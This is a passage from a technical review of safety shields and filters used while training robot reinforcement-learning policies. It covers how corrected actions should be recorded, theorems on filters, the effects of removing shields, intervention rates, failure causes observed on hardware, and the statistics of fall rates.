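With the plain reward, the learner comes to rely on the shield. It correctly estimates the value of lunging, which is 0.8 as long as the shield is on. A penalty above 0.2 makes the careful step the better choice.

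That threshold assumes that the careful step is the best the learner can do by itself. If the learner can also produce the steadying step, it can propose that step and earn 0.8 with no penalty, so even a tiny penalty is enough in principle. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, argue on similar grounds that an optimal policy under such a penalty would never need correcting. But some learners cannot copy their backup. In Google's simulated two-leg balance task, the learner could adjust only one of the three phase offsets that set the rhythm of the legs, while the backup could adjust all three.

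Recording the executed action correctly teaches the critic that the steadying step leads to 0.8. But the data contain no outcomes for proposed lunges, so nothing directly corrects the critic's estimate of 1.0 for the lunge. The error also spreads to earlier states. An off-policy critic such as SAC's values a state by the action that the current policy would take there, so its estimates one step earlier assume that the robot will lunge. At $\gamma=0.99$, it values reaching this state at 0.99, when the robot will get only 0.79. This overestimate encourages the policy to steer towards the state where the shield must intervene. Neural networks generalise between similar actions, so training on the steadying step may also lower the critic's estimate for the lunge, but the two actions are not very similar.

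The same rule works well when the critic does not overrate a bad action. If the critic had learned in simulation that the lunge was worth only 0.5, the record of the steadying step would give the learner an example of a better action than either of its own options. This is the argument for treating the backup as a teacher, and it is consistent with the trial in which the Simplex group's A1 walked safely after the group switched the teacher off.

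When the shield replaces a lunge proposed by the policy with a steadying step, an off-policy learner can store both actions, the step with its real reward and the lunge with a penalty. The critic then learns to assign a higher value to the step than to the lunge.

The rules also differ in whether old data stays correct when the shield changes. Recovery RL keeps training its safety critic while the learner trains, so the shield may later allow a lunge that it used to block. Old records would still credit the proposed lunge with 0.8. A record of an executed action stays correct because it describes the robot's physics, not the shield's behaviour.

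Under SOOPER's rule, the learner in the example would stop lunging once it found an action of its own worth more than 0.7. Wendl and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that treat the final reward as a setting to tune. SAILR's final reward of −1 discourages every intervention, and that makes more sense if the engineers plan to remove the shield.

### Why PPO needs the proposed action

Storing the executed action is valid for an off-policy method, whose critic can learn from actions from any source, but it biases PPO, which assumes that the current policy generated the data.

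A typical robot policy outputs a mean action $\mu$ and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. At the start of an update, a recorded action $a$ with advantage $A$ pushes the mean by an amount proportional to

$$A\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Let $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.1$, and suppose every action has an advantage of 1, so none is better than another. The learner's own actions fall evenly on both sides of the mean. An action at 0.1 pushes the mean up by 10 units and one at −0.1 pushes it down by 10, so on average the pushes cancel. Now suppose the shield executes 0.5 and this action is recorded as the learner's. It adds an upward push of 50, and no matching action at −0.5 cancels it. The mean moves towards the shield's action even though that action was no better than the others.

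The update can also discourage a corrective action. In the quadruped example, the critic expects a return of about 1.0 from this state, because the policy usually lunges there. The steadying step returns 0.8, so its advantage is −0.2, and PPO makes the step less likely even though it saved the robot. PPO's limit on the probability ratio keeps this change small but does not reverse it.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore state that on-policy methods must store the proposed action, paired with the outcome of the executed action. Daneshmand and colleagues raised the same problem in *SafeExplorer*. FARL is exposed to this bias because it trains with PPO and its training data includes the recovery actions. Its learner still improved over 50 episodes on each task, but the bias might be one reason it gained less than the unshielded learner.

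### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues prove that a learner can train behind a safety filter without losing any final performance, provided that the filter is perfect. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In a state $s$, the safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those after which every possible next state is still in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ meets two conditions:

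$$\phi(s,a)\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

It turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe proposal alone. The learner proposes $a$, the robot executes $\phi(s,a)$, and the data contains $a$ with no penalty. If training always starts inside $\Omega^*$, the theorem has three parts:

- The robot never fails during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.
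- An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one, under its usual conditions on step sizes and exploration.
- A policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any always-safe policy could achieve, as long as it runs through the same filter.

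The last part follows from a short argument. As the proposals range over all actions, the executed actions range over exactly the safe ones. For any estimate $V$ of future return,

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\Big\}.$$

The left side is the best a filtered learner can do from $s$, and the right side is the best a planner restricted to safe actions can do. The two problems satisfy the same equation in every state, so they have the same optimal values.

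If the steadying step is the best safe action in the quadruped example, the optimum is 0.8. The learner can reach it by proposing the steadying step, or by proposing the lunge and letting the filter substitute the steadying step. Both policies are optimal under the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the learner to act safely without the filter.

On hardware, the perfect-filter condition fails because interventions don't always keep the robot safe and can be unnecessary. Google's backup policy sometimes failed to prevent a fall. In an early test where neither method let the robot fall, Recovery RL's critic took over far more often than Google's fixed limits, so most of the critic's interventions were probably unnecessary. Blocking safe actions shrinks the set on the right-hand side of the equation, and the learner loses any reward those actions would have earned.

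A perfect filter also requires a limit on the size of random disturbances. SOOPER's theorem assumes normally distributed noise, under which a disturbance large enough to cause a violation is always possible, though very unlikely. No action can then guarantee that the next state is safe, so $\Omega^*$ is empty.

The theorem also assumes that the filter's output depends only on the current state and proposal. Google's hardware shield kept control for one second after each takeover, so the same proposal in the same pose could have different effects depending on when the takeover began. Adding the time since the takeover to the robot's state would fix this. A drop in battery voltage is harder to handle because it changes the robot's physics, which the theorem requires to stay the same.

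Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks and five random seeds. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come almost to a stop. This filter allowed no violations, and the learner's final return matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. However, it predicted the car's motion with the simulator itself, which has no equivalent on a real robot. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

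### Training the policy through the filter

The theorem applies to a policy that trains in the filtered environment. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, measured what happens when it does not. Their filter is a neural network that trains to change the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm acceptable. Its loss is

$$\|a^{\text{exec}}-a^{\text{prop}}\|^2+\lambda\big[Q_h(s,a^{\text{exec}})+\delta\big]_+,$$

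where the safety critic $Q_h$ predicts the worst harm still to come, with positive values meaning a violation. The margin $\delta$ adds some caution, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. PPO trains the task policy on the plain task reward and calculates its probability ratios from the proposed actions.

The study compared this arrangement with a policy trained without the filter, using two simulated tasks with three seeds each. It also included a policy trained through a finished filter with frozen weights.

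| Training | Car: return | Car: safe runs | Point mass: return | Point mass: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the filter as it learns | 19.20 | 100% | −220.64 | 100% |
| Through a finished filter | 18.46 | 100% | −221.09 | 99.98% |
| Not through the filter | 8.96 | 98.44% | −230.45 | 97.52% |

The car had to circle quickly without leaving its lane, and the point mass had to get as close as it could to a target outside its permitted range. The car's return fell by 53% when its policy had not trained through the filter. The filter chooses the acceptable action nearest to the policy's proposal, which may be a poor one for the task. A policy trained through the filter can learn which proposals lead to useful results.

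The policy did nearly as well with the finished filter, so it only needs practice with the filter and does not need to learn alongside it. In many hardware projects, engineers skip that practice by training the policy in simulation without a shield and adding one on the robot. Including the shield in the simulator would give the policy some experience with it before fine-tuning.

FAITH's filter also picks an action when no safe one exists, a case in which a perfect filter has nothing to choose from. When $\lambda$ is large, the first term of the loss has little effect, so the filter picks an action with almost the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues show that if the filter minimises its loss exactly, the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions.

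They applied this to a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to stay out of an area representing a person. The robot learned to fall away from the person when pushed hard, giving up its balance. It stayed out of the area in 85.45% of pushed runs, compared with 21.53% without a filter. In ordinary walking, it stayed out in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. They showed both behaviours on a real G1 but did not fine-tune the policy on it or count failures.

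### Intervening when the backup would be safer

SAILR is designed for removing the shield after training, and its trigger differs from Recovery RL's. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability of failure if the robot takes action $a$ and then follows the backup policy $\mu$. Recovery RL intervenes when a similar estimate passes a fixed threshold. SAILR intervenes when the proposal is riskier than the backup's own action by more than a margin $\eta$:

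$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta.$$

With $\eta=0.05$ and a fixed threshold of 0.10 for comparison, the two triggers can disagree in either direction:

| Situation | Risk of the proposal | Risk of the backup | Fixed threshold | SAILR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already off balance | 32% | 30% | Intervenes | Does not intervene |
| Walking steadily | 9% | 1% | Does not intervene | Intervenes |

In the first case the backup would barely help, so SAILR lets the learner continue. In the second, the proposed action is nine times as risky as the alternative, even though its absolute risk is below the threshold.

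After an intervention, the backup keeps driving the robot, but the learner's record ends with its rejected proposal and the reward of −1. Wagener and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under this rule never triggers the shield, as long as every state has at least one action that the shield accepts. All other rewards are between 0 and 1, so a policy that always picks an accepted action earns at least 0 from any state, whereas triggering the shield earns −1.

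SAILR's trigger meets this condition because the least risky action is never riskier than the backup's. A shield that monitors the robot's state does not meet it. For example, once Google's A1 passed its tilt limit, the backup took over regardless of which action the learner proposed. With such a shield, a learner may get a higher return by entering the trigger set. Suppose a fast gait earns 1 per step for ten steps and then always crosses the limit, which ends the episode with −1. At $\gamma=0.9$ its return is about 6.2. A slow gait that earns 0.5 per step forever has a return of 5, so the optimal policy still triggers the shield. A larger penalty would make the slow gait better in this example, but no fixed penalty is large enough in every case.

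Wagener and colleagues also bound the risk after removing the shield. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under SAILR's recording rule, its discounted probability of failure without the shield satisfies

$$P_{\text{fail}}(\hat\pi)\le\bar Q(s_0,\mu)+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon,$$

where the first term is the backup's estimated risk at the start, averaged over starting states, and $\sigma$ allows for errors in the risk estimate.

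The bound is useful only if all its terms are very small. At $\gamma=0.99$, a margin of $\eta=0.01$ adds 1 to the right side, so the bound no longer limits the probability. For $\sigma+\eta$ to add at most one percentage point, it must not exceed 0.0001. For $\varepsilon$ to add at most one more point, the learner's return must be within 0.01 of the best possible, on a scale that runs up to 100. Fine-tuning on a real robot is unlikely to reach that precision.

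Keeping the learner away from blocked actions can also reduce reward. The learned policy earns at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}P+\varepsilon$ less than any other policy, where $P$ is the discounted probability that the shield would have overridden the other policy. At $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is 2 points plus $\varepsilon$ on the same 100-point scale if $P$ is 1%, and 20 points plus $\varepsilon$ if $P$ is 10%. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR gives no conditions under which such interventions become rare as training continues. SOOPER's theory gives some, but it assumes that the shield stays on.

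### Taking the shield away

Two groups trained policies with shields in simulation and then tested them with the shield off. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a control barrier function, which limits how fast a robot may approach danger. If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle, the velocity $v$ must satisfy

$$\nabla h\cdot v\ge-\alpha h.$$

With $\alpha=2$ per second (an illustrative value), the robot may approach an obstacle at up to 1 metre per second from 50 centimetres away, but only 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. The shield changes the velocity only as much as needed to meet this limit. If the learner proposes driving at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle 20 centimetres away, the shield slows the robot to 0.4 metres per second. The learner also receives a penalty that grows with the size of the violation and of the correction. In the group's navigation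 task, with the same $\alpha$, the penalty for that proposal would be about 136 points, while a step of full-speed progress earns 20.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone, that had to fly a figure of eight. Their shield used a model of the drone to check that a safe path would remain after each action. They subtracted $w\,\|a^{\text{prop}}-a^{\text{exec}}\|^2$ from the reward and tried four values of the weight $w$.

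| Simulated task and training | Score | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, shield without penalty | Runs that reached the goal | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation, shield with penalty | Runs that reached the goal | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Drone, $w=0.1$ | Return, at most 250 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Drone, $w=1$ | Return, at most 250 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Drone, $w=10$ | Return, at most 250 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
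| Drone, $w=100$ | Return, at most 250 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The results fit the worked example. With no penalty or a weak one, the policies did well with the shield and badly without it. The drone got its best return at $w=1$, where it depended almost completely on the shield. Raising the penalty weight to 10 reduced that return by less than 2% and removed most of the dependence, although the result without the shield varied a lot between runs.

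In the navigation task, a policy trained with neither a shield nor a penalty reached the goal in 51.4% of runs. A policy trained with a shield but no penalty reached it less often once the shield was removed. It had never collided during training, so it had not learned to avoid the actions that cause collisions.

A policy trained with the penalty but no shield reached the goal in 91.9% of runs, nearly the same as the 92.7% for a policy trained with both. In this task, the final policy therefore learned mostly from the penalty, while the shield prevented collisions during training. The shield contributed more when the group added random disturbances to the motion. Without a shield at test time, the policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of runs, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

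A policy can perform its task well without the shield and still be unsafe. Even the navigation policy trained with both measures failed in 7.3% of runs without its shield, compared with 1.0% with it. All the drone policies broke their limits once the shield was off, including those whose returns barely changed. The figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it closely meant leaving that area. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the shield even when training penalises corrections.

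The evidence from real robots is thinner. Yang and colleagues at Caltech ran their policies on a real G1 humanoid without a shield, partly because noisy sensor estimates make a shield unreliable. The robot slowed down or turned away when its commands would have driven it into obstacles. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy without the safety training. The team reports no success rates and did no training on the robot. The stair-climbing training also included a target foot height that depended on the stair ahead. If the other policy lacked that target, the safety training may not explain the whole difference.

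The policies flown on the real Crazyflie were again trained only in simulation, and the shield was on during every flight. Over five flights each, the policy trained with the shield at $w=1$ averaged a return of 316.1 out of 375. The policy trained with a penalty for breaking the limits but no shield averaged 311.7, and the one trained with neither averaged 263.5. Training with the shield was clearly better than ignoring the limits, but only slightly better than using a penalty alone.

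The drone experiments also suggest that a shield can speed up learning, which FARL's results on a real arm did not show. In simulation, the learner with the shield, the penalty and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 than the learner without them. Safe starting states alone improved learning considerably, so the shield's interventions account for only part of the speedup. Each training step took about five times as long to compute, but this matters less on a real robot because it cannot run faster than real time.

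### What a falling intervention rate can mean

Removing the shield is often too risky in hardware studies, so researchers report how often it intervenes. Improvement in the policy is only one of several possible causes of a decline in interventions.

If interventions become less frequent during training, the learner may have found better actions for the same situations. It may also have learned to move less, since a robot that stands still rarely triggers the shield. Suppose walking earns a reward of 0.3 per step, and the backup takes over in a quarter of the steps, with a penalty of 1 for each. Walking then earns an average of 0.05 per step, so a robot that earns 0.1 per step for standing upright gets more reward by not moving.

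Another possible cause is that the robot meets fewer difficult situations. In the made-up numbers below, the overall rate roughly halves in two ways.

| | Steps in difficult states | Intervention rate there | Intervention rate elsewhere | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14.0% |
| Later, better actions | 20% | 24% | 3% | 7.2% |
| Later, fewer difficult states | 5% | 50% | 5% | 7.3% |

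In the last row, interventions fall even though the policy handles difficult states no better than before. The policy may have learned to avoid those states, which is still useful for safety. But interventions can also fall without any learning if the researchers move the robot to a smoother floor, give it easier commands, reduce exploration noise or change the shield.

A few measurements can separate these explanations:

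- Task performance without the penalty, such as distance covered or speed, reveals timidity. The penalised reward can rise simply because the robot does less.
- Tests of the early and late policies from the same starting states, with the same commands and pushes, show whether conditions have become easier. Both policies should run without exploration noise and under the same version of the shield.
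- If the shield checks proposed actions, engineers can feed states recorded early in training to the late policy and count how many of its proposals the shield would reject. The robot does not have to move.
- Repeated trials with the shield off show whether the policy depends on it. A robot hanging from loose ropes could do these with less danger, while the shield keeps running in the background and logs when it would have intervened.

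Google's three tasks show why a decline in interventions has to be interpreted in context. In the energy-saving task, interventions almost disappeared, but the robot also learned to step more slowly. The reward favoured slow steps because they use less energy, and they may also be easier to balance. In the catwalk task, interventions declined even though the reward favoured placing the feet close together, which makes the robot less stable, so the decline is better evidence of skill. In two-leg balance, the learner improved, but the backup still controlled most of the steps at the end. Yang and colleagues do not report testing the learned policies with the shield off in any of the three tasks.

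## Failures that remain on hardware

Robots still fall, collide and exceed limits while their shields are switched on. The fine-tuning studies rarely trace these failures to a cause. Three tests of learned shields on real robots give more detail, although the shielded policies were no longer learning. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests a shield on an arm that pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses an arm that heats wax and pours rice. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot hand that must move objects in its fingers without dropping them.

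| Cause | What happened on a real robot |
|---|---|
| The trigger fires too late | With looser limits, the backup took over too late to steady Google's A1 in two-leg balance |
| The backup policy transfers badly | Google's simulation-trained backup worked less well on the A1 than a tuned MPC, but the group gives no fall counts for the comparison |
| The safety critic misjudges real states | The surgical robot hit obstacles without Recovery RL's recovery policy ever taking over |
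| Switching between gaits destabilises the robot | **No hardware case found.** Simulated robots wobbled in the pacing task |
| The look-ahead is too slow to run on board | Google removed it from the A1, but no report traces a fall to its absence |
| Sensing is wrong or incomplete | A shield with only a colour camera left a pan on a hotplate in 17 of 20 trials |
| Sensing is delayed | **No hardware case found** |
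| The situation lies outside the training data | A shield let the Jenga tower collapse in 82% of 50 replayed runs |

### Late triggers, weak backups and slow predictions

If a robot falls while the backup is in control, the trigger may have fired too late or the backup may have been too weak. These causes are hard to separate, because a better backup could recover from states where the current one cannot. Yang and colleagues show one such failure on video and attribute it to both causes.

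Engineers could investigate a fall like this in a simulator by starting the backup from earlier and earlier points in the recording. If the backup succeeds from a slightly earlier state, an earlier trigger would probably have prevented the fall. If it fails even from an ordinary stance, the backup itself needs improvement. Engineers would still need to check the result on the robot, because the simulator may not accurately model the physics that caused the fall.

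Gait switching could also have contributed to the A1's falls in two-leg balance, because each takeover probably forced the robot to change from hopping to a steadier stance. Yang and colleagues do not link the falls to that change, so the only evidence for this cause comes from simulation.

A shield can reserve a slow look-ahead for decisions that can wait. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) shields a Unitree Go2 by changing its planned footsteps. When its simulator predicts a collision, the shield tries hundreds of variations of the next five footsteps and picks a safer plan. Even on a desktop graphics card, it can do this only 3 times a second, while the walking policy acts 50 times a second.

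The policy keeps the robot balanced in the meantime, so a late plan does not make it fall over. But the plan can be a third of a second old, and a robot walking at 0.5 metres per second covers 17 centimetres in that time. This delay is acceptable for stepping around a box whose position is known, as Shirwatkar and colleagues assume, but too long for catching a slip.

### What the sensors miss

Kim and colleagues designed their wax test so that the danger was not visible. A Franka arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the shield had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The shield used a world model trained on 180 recorded lifts to predict what the cameras would show after each action. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 17 with only the colour camera.

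The main problem was the colour-only shield's backup policy. On average, the shield intervened before the wax overheated, but the backup usually left the pan where it was. In one recorded lift, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, so the backup had apparently not learned that lifting helps. An inaccurate model can therefore impair the backup policy as well as the trigger.

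Kim and colleagues then trained a third model that received only colour images but also had to predict the infrared images. Its shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it still estimated the temperature poorly and intervened at widely varying times. An extra sensor may therefore help even if engineers use it only to collect training data.

In the rice test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be full or empty, so the camera could detect a spill only once it had happened. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the colour-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once.

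The group used these 50 spills to choose a stricter threshold for each shield, aiming to miss about 12% of spills. Both shields then let rice spill in 7 of 50 new runs, or 14%. But the colour-only shield, lacking touch information, achieved this only by stopping 41 of 50 harmless movements with an empty bottle, compared with 20 for the shield with touch.

This kind of calibration would be harder to trust during fine-tuning because it assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which becomes less true as the learner's behaviour changes. It also requires recorded failures, which are acceptable when a robot is handling rice but much less so when the robot itself falls.

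Chuang and colleagues tested the same shield design with better and worse sensing. They trained the robot hand's policies in simulation and then kept them fixed. The shield adds a learned correction to each action, and a single weight controls how cautious the shield is. The hand had to move each of four objects (a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck) to a long series of target positions at six wrist angles. Each version attempted 1,200 targets.

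| Sensing | Drops without shield | Drops with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 16 | 4 | 75% |
| Depth camera on the wrist | 88 | 46 | 48% |

With motion capture, the shield lowered the share of targets reached from 95.2% to 91.5%. The shield reduced drops from 16 to 4, or by 75%. If the drops were independent, these counts are consistent with a true reduction of about 22% to 94%, so the shield very likely helped, but the 75% estimate is imprecise. The camera made both the policy and the shield worse, and the two effects cannot be separated using the table.

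Several fine-tuning experiments also relied on motion capture. Daneshmand and colleagues used it to measure the Go2's position and velocity, and Wendl and colleagues used it to track their small race car. Their shields might perform worse with onboard sensors.

Delayed sensing probably causes failures too, but none of the hardware reports isolates such a failure. Li and colleagues' FARL arm runs at about five updates a second, so a ball rolling at 0.5 metres per second moves about 10 centimetres between updates, which could make a rescue late. In the FAITH tests, a humanoid kept using its last laser scan until the next one arrived, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify the effects of delay or sensor noise.

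### Hazards missing from the training data

A world model can also make confident but wrong predictions about situations absent from its training data. The Jenga study tested this with a shield introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), where it stopped an arm from spilling sweets out of a bag. Like FARL's shield, it predicts failures with a world model. But a Jenga tower can collapse in many ways, and the 720 recorded runs included only 90 failures. The model could wrongly predict that the tower would stay up after an unfamiliar push.

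Seo and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty much as SOOPER does, by how strongly a group of networks disagree about the next state, but they subtracted the randomness that each network expects. Their new shield treats too much disagreement as a failure in its own right. With $u$ as the disagreement and $\epsilon$ as its limit, the safety margin is

$$\ell=\min\{\ell_{\text{known}},\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

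where $\ell_{\text{known}}$ is the margin to failures that the model recognises, $\kappa$ is a positive constant and a negative margin means failure. Take $\kappa=1$, $\epsilon=1$ and a known margin of 0.5. A familiar movement with $u=0.4$ keeps its margin of 0.5. An unfamiliar push with $u=1.3$ gets $-0.3$, so the shield avoids it even though the model predicts no collapse.

On a real Franka arm, the group replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the original shield and 8% with the new one. The new shield intervened more than twice as often, even though the original had a more cautious takeover threshold.

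The replay overstates how much the new shield would help in ordinary use, because every replayed action sequence came from a failed run. In a simulated test of a related block-pulling task with 1,000 random starting positions, the policy failed in 41% of runs without a shield, 30% with the original shield and 20% with the new one. With a different policy trained to imitate demonstrations, the original shield raised failures from 44% to 51%. The new shield lowered them to 15%, but 28% of its runs ended in neither success nor failure.

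The limit $\epsilon$ comes with a statistical guarantee that the shield rarely raises false alarms, meaning that it rarely flags situations like those in its training data. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar hazards the shield misses.

Seo and colleagues also describe stopping the robot and asking for help when even the backup's action is unfamiliar. In their demonstrations, the arm halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Stopping is usually safe for an arm but not for a quadruped in the middle of a jump.

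### How little a clean short run proves

Google's A1 learned its energy-saving gait for 45 minutes without a fall. To see how much this proves, suppose falls happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of no falls in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

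For 45 minutes without a fall, the upper bound on the fall rate is 4 falls an hour. If both tasks had the same rate, adding the catwalk's 29 minutes without a fall brings the total to 74 minutes and lowers the bound to about 2.4 falls an hour. Showing that a robot falls less than once in 100 hours would take about 300 hours without a fall.

A short test of the robot hand can miss failures. The hand's four versions ran for 13.3 hours in total. If each ran for a quarter of that time, the shielded version with motion capture dropped an object about 1.2 times an hour. At that rate, it would get through a 45-minute test without a drop about 40% of the time.

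The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful during fine-tuning because every update changes the policy. If the rate varies, the chance of a clean run becomes

$$\exp\left(-\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,dt\right),$$

so $3/T$ still bounds the average rate over the run. But the average says little about the final policy, which may be better or worse than the earlier ones. If the last update came five minutes before the end, those five clean minutes alone put the bound for the final policy at 36 falls an hour.

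Falls may also cluster, for example when a battery runs low or a joint works loose. A run without falls on a single day is then weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Why the counts cannot be pooled

Adding the studies together would give more hours, but they count different things.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, A1 | The body is less than 10 cm off the ground | Falls |
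| Daneshmand and colleagues, SLowRL | A fall, a collision or a joint beyond its limit | Failures per training run |
| Li and colleagues, FARL | A collision or a ball out of bounds | Time steps on the real arm, episodes in simulation |
| Wendl and colleagues, small race car | Hitting a tyre or leaving the arena | Cost per episode, which rises with speed for tyre hits |
| Remonda and colleagues, full-size race car | An unsuccessful episode, with a separate 1 m off-track limit for valid times | Episodes |
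| Cai and colleagues, forest quadruped | Losing balance or colliding | Episodes |
| Shirwatkar and colleagues, Go2 | Touching an obstacle | Time steps |
| Chuang and colleagues, robot hand | Dropping the object | Drops |

Suppose one quadruped falls twice in an hour and another leans against a box for two seconds. At 50 steps per second, the second robot has 100 failures if researchers count time steps, but one if they count events. Comparing those 100 time steps with the first robot's two falls would make the second robot look 50 times as dangerous.

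Failure rates from different studies would be hard to compare even if all were converted to events per hour, because a failure can mean a full-size car leaving its track or a robot hand dropping a rubber duck. Some robots also attempt much harder tasks than others, and a study that ends an episode at the first failure cannot record a second one.

Comparisons within one study are safer, but the unit can matter there too, as it does for FARL's count of time steps.

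### What the reports leave out

The results rarely include motor wear, even though protecting the hardware is a main reason for using a shield. The closest measure is from Daneshmand and colleagues, who recorded how much the robot's action changed from one step to the next. During fine-tuning of the trot, this change fell by 89% with low-rank updates and by 39% with full fine-tuning. For the jump, it fell by 36% and 6%, respectively. Smoother commands probably strain the gears less, but motor temperatures and records of replaced parts would be more direct evidence of wear.

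Near misses are also rarely reported, though they could reveal a weak shield before anything breaks. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes one on a wheeled robot driving among ten cylinders. The robot briefly crossed the boundary its shield was supposed to enforce, but an extra safety margin around the obstacles prevented a collision. On the full-size race car, the conventional reference controller ran 0.87 metres off the track. The limit was 1 metre, so its record shows no failures.

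Human rescues can make a robot look safer than it is. If an operator grabs a leaning robot just before it falls, the run looks clean in the log unless the researchers record the rescue. Yang and colleagues state that nobody had to reset the A1 by hand in its two walking tasks. FARL's count of time steps does not show how many times a person had to help.

Failures after training are the other major omission, as Google's published fall counts cover only the learning runs. Hardware evidence can be limited even in studies without learning on the robot. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests each of its shields for a jumping Go2 in 1,000 simulated episodes, but for the real robot it reports only that the successful behaviour transferred.

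A long test of the finished policy would also avoid the problem of the changing fall rate, since the policy would stay the same. Eight hours without a fall would put the upper bound at about 0.4 falls an hour, as long as wear and changes in the surroundings did not alter the rate.
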